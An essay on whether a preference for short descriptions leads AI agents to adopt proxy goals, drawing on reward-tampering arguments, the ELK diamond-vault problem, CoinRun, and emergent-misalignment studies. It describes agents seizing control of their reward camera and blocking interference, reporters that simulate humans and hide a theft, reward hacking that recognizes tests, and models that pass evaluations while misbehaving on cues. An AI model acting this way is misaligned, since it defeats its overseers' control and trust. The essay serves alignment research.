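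Many people would keep the original even if offered a perfect copy, so their refusal to exchange isn't only a precaution against replacements, which usually turn out worse. Another objection is that Cohen's view favors whatever happens to exist. If the painter had made a different picture that day, we would now be attached to that one. Cohen could accept this. Parents know they would have loved a different child if they had had one, but they don't conclude that the child they have is replaceable. Cohen's view also allows a large enough gain to outweigh the reason to keep something.

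For an agent, the difference is whether its goal refers to a kind or to particular things. An agent with the goal "good paintings" would replace the museum's collection whenever it could make a better one. To act as Cohen recommends, it would also need a way to locate and track each existing painting, which takes far more bits to specify than the kind does. A short rule such as "every good painting that exists today" would take fewer bits, but it would treat the eraser as worthless.

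### One's own child

A parent's attachment to a child is personal in Cohen's sense. An agent that already knows who the parent is can locate the child in far fewer bits than Hutter's numbering of all humans takes, because "child of this person" needs only a definition of parenthood and a bit or two to choose among siblings. This description is short because it starts from the parent, and an equally short one starting from a stranger would locate a different child.

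Other minds can also find out that someone is Ann's daughter, from birth records, relatives' memories or a DNA comparison. Any agent that studied the family would probably represent this fact, but that doesn't give the agent Ann's reason to care more about her daughter than about other children. The example supports Wentworth's distinction between values and their inputs.

The version of a relationship that is easiest to locate is not always the one that matters. A definition of "daughter" in terms of shared DNA might be shorter than one that mentions years of care, because it doesn't have to describe minds or families. But it would leave out adopted daughters, whose parents usually love them just as much.

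### A fast mind and a slow one

Suppose two computers run the same person's mind through the same hour of experience, but one is so much smaller and faster that its address takes 20 more bits. An agent that halved its concern for each extra bit would give the mind on that computer about a millionth of the weight it gives the other. Few people would accept this. The person's thoughts and feelings can be worked out from either computer and don't depend on the hardware, so they are a natural latent over the two. In this case, what most people value matches the natural abstraction rather than the weights based on address length.

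Wei Dai's *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007) raises doubts about using weights like these to make decisions. Dai imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded him to a computer and throws a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 duplicates of him, for a total of 91 copies. Every copy must then guess whether the die landed on 0, and all of them give the same answer. If they are right, the scientist will support Dai's family. Across the ten possible outcomes there are 100 copies, and 91 of them are in the world where the die landed on 0. Counting copies this way gives a 91% probability that he is in that world. But Dai would guess "not 0", because that is right in nine outcomes out of ten and he cares about his family's fate, not the number of copies of him.

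Finney agreed that one should make this choice, even if the copies had time to become different people. He took this as a sign that the thought experiment was flawed, while Dai thought the theory was flawed. The example shows that a weight can be right as a belief and still be the wrong guide to what matters. But Dai's alternative keeps weights for outcomes, so it doesn't by itself determine how an agent should compare a small mind with a large one.

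In a reply to Christiano's argument about thick computers, Dai asked whether someone who lived in the computer two atoms thick would really be indifferent between moving to a thinner one and flipping a coin to decide whether to be shut down. Both options halve the person's weight. He suggested treating the weight as a measure of how much we care. If human value is complex, he argued, there is no reason for that measure to be as simple as possible. It could be related to 2^-L and still depend on other things.

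This gives us much less reason to accept the strange results. The formula's main attraction is its simplicity, which is a good reason to prefer one theory of physics to another, but a weak reason to prefer one account of what we care about if we already believe the correct account is long. But with a complex measure of care, we might have to settle questions that don't arise under the simple formula, such as when extra value appears as a thick computer splits in two.

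## Would a preference for short descriptions steer an AI to proxies?

If the correct description of what people value is long, an agent that prefers short descriptions may settle on a proxy, something with a shorter description that has matched what people value in every past case. The picture on a security monitor is a proxy for the diamond in the vault, and so is the report a guard types after looking at the monitor.

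Some proxies can be located with far fewer bits than the things they stand for. We supposed earlier that defining a person in terms of particles takes 100,000 bits. Suppose also that the designers keep their tags in a file that starts in a particular cubic micrometer of a memory chip, a place that takes about 327 bits to specify. The locator also needs rules for following the chip through time and for matching each region of the world to its entry in the file. Nobody has written those rules, but if they took 5,000 bits, the full description of "whatever the file lists for this region" would be almost 20 times shorter than the definition of a person.

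The file also matches every tag, including the mistakes. If a designer once tagged a mannequin as a person, the file matches that tag but the correct definition of "person" doesn't. An agent that took the contents of the file as its goal could get as many "people" as it liked by editing the file.

A preference for short descriptions is less likely to steer an AI to proxies for things that have brief physical definitions. Diamond, for example, is made of atoms with six protons, each bonded to four others of the same kind. That definition might take a few hundred bits once the model has a definition of a proton, about as many as the address of the chip. Nobody knows of a definition that short for people, health or friendship.

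### How much evidence outweighs 40 bits

Suppose the shortest locator for a proxy is 40 bits shorter than the shortest one for the target, the goal the designers intended. A prior that halves a goal's weight for each extra bit in its locator then gives the proxy about 1.1 trillion times as much weight as the target. Suppose also that whenever the two goals differ, what the agent observes has probability 0.9 if the target is the goal and 0.1 if the proxy is. By Bayes' rule, each such case shifts the ratio of their weights toward the target by a factor of nine, or 3.17 bits. After 12 cases the proxy still leads by almost 4 to 1. After 13 the target leads by 2.3 to 1, and after 20 it leads by 11 million to 1.

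This assumes every case favors the target. If the target is right and its probabilities are accurate, one case in ten will go the other way and cancel a favorable one. The average gain is then about 2.5 bits per case, so it takes about 16 cases to overcome 40 bits.

Only cases where the proxy and the target differ help the agent tell them apart. If both give the same probability to everything the agent sees, the ratio stays at a trillion to one however many cases it sees. If they differ in one case out of 10,000, the agent needs about 130,000 cases to see 13 that help. Designers can therefore save a lot of data by looking for cases that separate the two. For example, 13 correctly tagged imitation diamonds do more to rule out "glitters" than a million ordinary diamonds.

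But the tags have to be correct in those cases. If the proxy is "what the designers believe", it differs from the target only when the designers are wrong, and then the tags match the proxy. Each such case moves the ratio 3.17 bits toward the proxy, so collecting more of them makes the problem worse.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called the reward and learns to get more of it. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent of this type would probably try to control the process that delivers the number. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

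Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and software reads the digits and passes the number to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses explain the past rewards equally well. The reward could equal the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera films, which he calls the proximal model because it refers to something closer to the agent in the chain of causes. Every other link in the chain, such as the wire from the camera, gives another hypothesis.

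Counting bits doesn't clearly favor either model, and the difference is probably small. If the box has a volume of one liter and the camera's sensor a volume of one cubic centimeter, the box's address is about 10 bits shorter. But a program that has found either one can find the other nearby, and both programs need a rule for reading digits.

This rough parity is enough for Cohen's argument, given his other assumptions. He assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from, that it plans rationally and sees the value of information, and that it doesn't start out nearly certain of the distal model. He also assumes that it can easily test the two models and that gaining control of the process is possible. For example, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number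 on the paper, which refutes the distal model. The best plan under the proximal model is then to make sure that nobody can ever interfere with the camera's input.

The third of these assumptions fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess and scores the result. A program that can only make chess moves would also struggle to test which hypothesis is right. But an agent that does useful work in the world already has to model computers and cameras, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

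One of the interviewers suggested putting sheets of paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent to disregard those rewards. Cohen replied that the signal to disregard them, such as a button press, would become part of the proximal model: the reward is the number the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. This makes the proximal model slightly longer, and he was interested in whether designers could make it so long that the agent would never consider it. Extra length can stop an agent from running the test but can't change the result. If the distal model gives zero probability to what the agent observes, the agent rules it out, whether it was shorter than the proximal model by 40 bits or by 400.

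*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) makes the same point about AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every computable model of its environment. One of those models is "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". Because that model is true, it will likely come to dominate the agent's beliefs. The preference for short descriptions affects only how soon that happens.

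An agent whose goal is reward by definition is right to choose the proxy, because it wants to know what produces its reward, and the camera does. An agent that instead treats reward as evidence about a goal can run the same test and conclude that the paper has made the evidence unreliable. It would still pursue the goal, just as a navigator who finds a magnet deflecting the compass still wants to go north. The experiment doesn't show which of these two agents training produces, and the Hear This Idea interview also discusses the objection that trained systems may not aim at reward at all.

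Another response is to keep the proxy goal but remove the motive for tampering. Cohen and his coauthors describe an agent that runs in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about reward in the current episode. The episode ends when the operator leaves, so the agent has already received its reward by the time it can affect anything outside. Under a formal assumption for which they offer some experimental support, they prove that such an agent eventually learns that intervening in the outside world won't bring it more reward. The design protects people from the agent, but the agent still pursues the proxy instead of their goals. The design is also impractical to build because the agent must simulate the whole world.

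### Translating the model or predicting the human

A person's report is a different type of proxy, because people can be wrong about things the agent knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would end with the diamond gone and the camera still showing it, perhaps because a robber has put a screen with a fake picture in front of the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the picture, so the designers add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal state.

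The reporter is trained on cases that people fully understand. Two possible reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, would give the same answers on all of them. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the concepts people use, such as "the diamond is in the vault", and answers from those. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. When a robber hides the theft perfectly, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

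The translator seems shorter than the simulator when the predictor is simple. To answer one question, it needs definitions of a few concepts in terms of the predictor's variables, whereas the simulator needs an entire model of a human, including how that person draws conclusions. But the simulator's length stays the same as the predictor grows. Translating "how many people are in the room?" is easy if the predictor represents the world as rigid objects. If it uses molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer lengthens the translation, which may eventually become longer than the human model.

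That comparison counts the human model as part of the simulator. But if the predictor already models people in detail, the simulator needs only an address for the guard's brain in that model and rules for reading off what she would type. So a better predictor could make the simulator shorter even as it makes the translator longer.

The translator has an advantage if the predictor has stored "diamond in the vault" as a concept for its own use, because naming a stored concept takes few bits. But "what the guard will conclude" also helps predict the future, and if the predictor has stored that too, naming either one takes about the same number of bits. The choice then depends on the tags, and Christiano and colleagues note that any mistake in them favors the simulator, which copies the mistake.

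They also consider penalties on features other than length. The table gives why each penalty might favor the translator and how training could still select a simulator.

| What the designers penalize | Why this might favor the translator | How the simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Length | It defines a few concepts instead of a whole human model | A large enough predictor makes translation longer than the human model |
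| Computing time | It can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached | Drawing a human's conclusions may be easy in all the training cases |
| Relying on the end of the predictor's computation | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the picture | It may become clear early on that the human won't notice a theft |
| Working with many different predictors | It relies on details of one predictor, while the simulator needs only the video | The simulator can store a description of the right predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
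| Inconsistent answers across cases | Honest answers fit together automatically | The simulator can look for answers that pass every check a human can apply |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A reporter that simulates a human can earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that fit the video. When simulating a human is much simpler than translating the state, it is still simpler with this trick added.

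Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so the counterexamples only had to be possible and don't show that real systems will learn to simulate people. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The important result for a rule based on program length is that which reporter is shorter can change as the predictor grows, so a test on a small system could find that the shortest reporter is honest and tell us little about a large one.

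### What trained systems have learned

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported that a trained agent had settled on a proxy in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skillfully. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had coincided on every training level, so more training on those levels could not have distinguished the two goals. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure less common.

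Program length doesn't obviously explain why the agent chose the right-hand end. The game's own code has a symbol for a coin, so a program that could read that code could specify "reach the coin" about as briefly as any other goal. But the agent had only the pixels on the screen. Running right also helped on every level, and the agent could learn it without recognizing a coin.

Training adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps that each reduce the error a little, so it tends to find solutions close to what the network already does, rather than the shortest program. A very short program can compute the parity of a long row of bits, but networks trained in the usual way have great difficulty learning the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. They can, however, memorize thousands of randomly assigned labels, which no short program reproduces. Stopping training early and keeping the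 weights small both discourage complicated solutions, but which solutions count as complicated depends on the network, not on program length. So a claim that AI systems will prefer a proxy because it has a short description in physics also requires showing that the proxy is easy for the network to learn.

Reward hacking can lead an AI to a proxy in a different way. It means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by writing a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers. The proxy then gets more reward than the target, so the training data favor it even if its description is no shorter. Making descriptions of the proxy longer wouldn't prevent this unless the penalty for length outweighed the extra reward.

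More recent experiments test how far such habits spread. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example advising users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that others have since produced it by training models on bad advice and on reward hacking, both in harmless tasks and in the reinforcement learning that companies use to train their products.

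In their own experiments, Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on thirteen narrow datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight types of bad behavior, from deception to flattery. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no increase in bad behavior, which rules out the prompts as the cause. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

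Emergent misalignment looks like a tie between a broad description and a narrow one. The training data contain only insecure code, so "behave badly" and "behave badly when writing code" fit them equally well. The narrow description needs an extra clause. If that clause takes 10 bits, a preference for short descriptions favors the broad one by about 1,000 to 1, and more examples of code can't reduce those odds.

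Several findings suggest that the broad version is also easier for a network to learn. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, cited by Domingues and colleagues, produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, a small addition to a network's weights. Such an adapter can alter a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights using 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for solutions that performed as well on the narrow task but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong ones, though one search can't rule them out.

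Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity on particular questions before the narrow training predicted how badly it would answer them afterward. Much of the pattern was therefore already in the model, presumably from the text it had learned from. If networks store something like "harmful" or "villainous" as a concept, broad moral categories may be among the easiest things to point a language model at.

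That would make it easier to teach a system good conduct from a few examples, but also easier to teach it bad conduct by accident. The stored category might also be a proxy, such as "what a villain in a story would do", which leaves out harms that villains in stories don't commit. There also seems to be more than one category. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behavior could differ greatly in which behaviors had increased. They also cite work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice gave directly harmful recommendations.

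Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think that narrow training strengthens a misaligned persona, and others that the model infers an intention behind the data. Others, including Soligo, point to the training process itself, where general misalignment may be easier to learn than a narrow version. Some attempts to remove the problem have only hidden it, leaving models that pass the standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues. Those models seem to have learned this extra condition once the data included cases that required it.

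### Letting only natural latents compete

One repair is to accept only natural latents as candidates and prefer those that can be located with the shortest descriptions. This excludes many of the targets that make a preference for short descriptions alone look absurd, such as the spin of a conspicuous electron or a scrambled definition that happens to fit a thousand tags. But it doesn't exclude sensor readings, because a digital reading has copies in the sensor, the wire, the memory and the log, and is a nearly perfect natural latent over them.

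Even when the parts are different sensors, one sensor's report can have a lower total error than the fact it measures. Suppose a camera and a pressure plate each report whether the diamond is on its pedestal, each is wrong 1% of the time independently of the other, and the diamond is there half the time. The two reports are independent given the diamond's presence or absence, so the diamond's presence has a mediation error of zero. Each report leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the presence, for a total error of 0.162 bits. The camera's report also has a mediation error of zero, because once you know it, looking at the camera again gives no more information about the plate. Its total error is therefore only the 0.140 bits of uncertainty that remain about the camera's report once you know the plate's.

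So the camera's report is a slightly better natural latent than the diamond's presence. A rule that accepted total errors up to 0.15 bits would admit the proxy and exclude the target. Adding a third sensor with the same error rate doesn't reverse this. The total error becomes 0.242 bits for the diamond's presence and 0.241 for "what most of the sensors show". These two variables differ in only about 3 cases in 10,000, and under the theory they are almost the same thing. In those few cases most of the sensors are wrong about the diamond, and a thief could make such cases common.

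The rule also leaves out things that people value but that other parts of the world don't reveal, such as the original painting after an unrecorded swap or the happiness of a friend who has disappeared. A more ordinary example is the seat of a chair molded from one piece of plastic. People know where the seat is because they sit on it, but nothing in the plastic marks its edge.

### Tracking the particular, generalizing the kind

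Another fix is to handle goals about one particular stone separately from goals about diamonds in general. Redundancy identifies the kind of object, as it did for the customer who asked for "one of those". To identify a particular stone, a tracking locator starts from a region the designers mark. If that region is in the vault, the picture on the monitor is not a candidate, however short its description is.

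Making the mark is difficult because the designers need to identify a region in the AI's world model, which may be written in terms they can't read. Identifying that region is the translator's job. If the designers supply a photograph of the stone instead, the agent must find "the thing that caused this photograph", which could be the stone, the light that reached the lens or a good reproduction of the stone.

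When a particular object survives in two places, like the sawn stone, the tracker has no correct way to continue. The same happens when a bacterium divides, or when someone replaces every plank of a ship and builds a second ship from the old planks. A person who cared about the ship would have or form a view on which one to follow, and the tracker needs that view as an extra input. The method doesn't apply to things with no location, such as a promise or a fair trial.

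### Letting a few examples choose

An AI might learn its goal the way Wentworth and Lorell think children learn words, by choosing among meanings it has already narrowed down. If it has a million natural candidates, and each yes-or-no example rules out half of those that remain, 20 examples are enough to identify one. We estimated earlier that identifying "person" without such a list could take a million examples.

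The list also makes proxies easier to find. Only a few natural definitions fit the examples, so a designer can go through them and look for a case that separates them. The designer couldn't do this with arbitrary definitions, because there are always more that fit. If "diamond in the vault" and "diamond on the monitor" are both left, the designer can stage a theft while the monitor still shows the diamond, and have someone in the vault supply the correct label.

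That case rules out "what the guard at the monitor believes", but not "what the person in the vault believes". Another staged case, in which a fake fools the person in the vault but a laboratory test exposes it, rules out that proxy too. Each round leaves a proxy that depends on a better-informed observer, so it differs from the truth in fewer cases. No round can rule out "what the best-informed human believes", because no human can supply a correct tag when that person is wrong. Such cases can arise when an AI understands the vault better than any person does, and they are the ones where its answers matter most.

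Examples also don't help if the target is missing from the list of candidates. If a person's goal depends on a distinction that the AI has never needed for prediction, the person would get the nearest natural candidate instead, and might not be able to tell from the AI's answers.

### Keeping several meanings in play

An agent could keep every candidate meaning that fits the examples rather than choosing one, but weighting the candidates by a prior that favors short descriptions gives little protection. Suppose the target is "the diamond is in the vault" and a proxy, "the monitor shows a diamond", has a description 40 bits shorter. If the agent guards the vault, each has a 99% chance of being true. If it covers the camera with a picture of the diamond, the monitor is certain to show a diamond, but the diamond has only a 50% chance of staying in the vault. The agent covers the camera, because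 the target has only about a trillionth of the weight.

If the agent weights the two candidates equally, guarding the vault scores 99% and the picture scores 75%. It also prefers guarding if it judges each plan by the candidate on which that plan does worst. Under this more cautious rule, a proxy gains nothing by being short as long as the target is also on the list. In the interview, Cohen discussed risk-averse agents as one of the safer designs.

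The worst-case rule works badly when candidate definitions conflict for ordinary reasons. Suppose "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is in this vault" both fit the examples, and the building catches fire. Carrying the diamond outside violates the second definition, and leaving it in the vault violates the first. Longer lists make such conflicts more common, and if the agent keeps every definition that fits the data, almost any plan will violate at least one of them. The agent then does nothing, which can also destroy what people value.

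The AI could ask someone which meaning they intended. Cohen and colleagues' sealed-room agent does something similar, handing control to a human mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn and that shrinks over time. Asking settles the case of the fire because the person can see both options and prefers one. It fails if the agent knows about a theft that is hidden from the person, who would then sincerely approve a plan that keeps the monitor showing a diamond.
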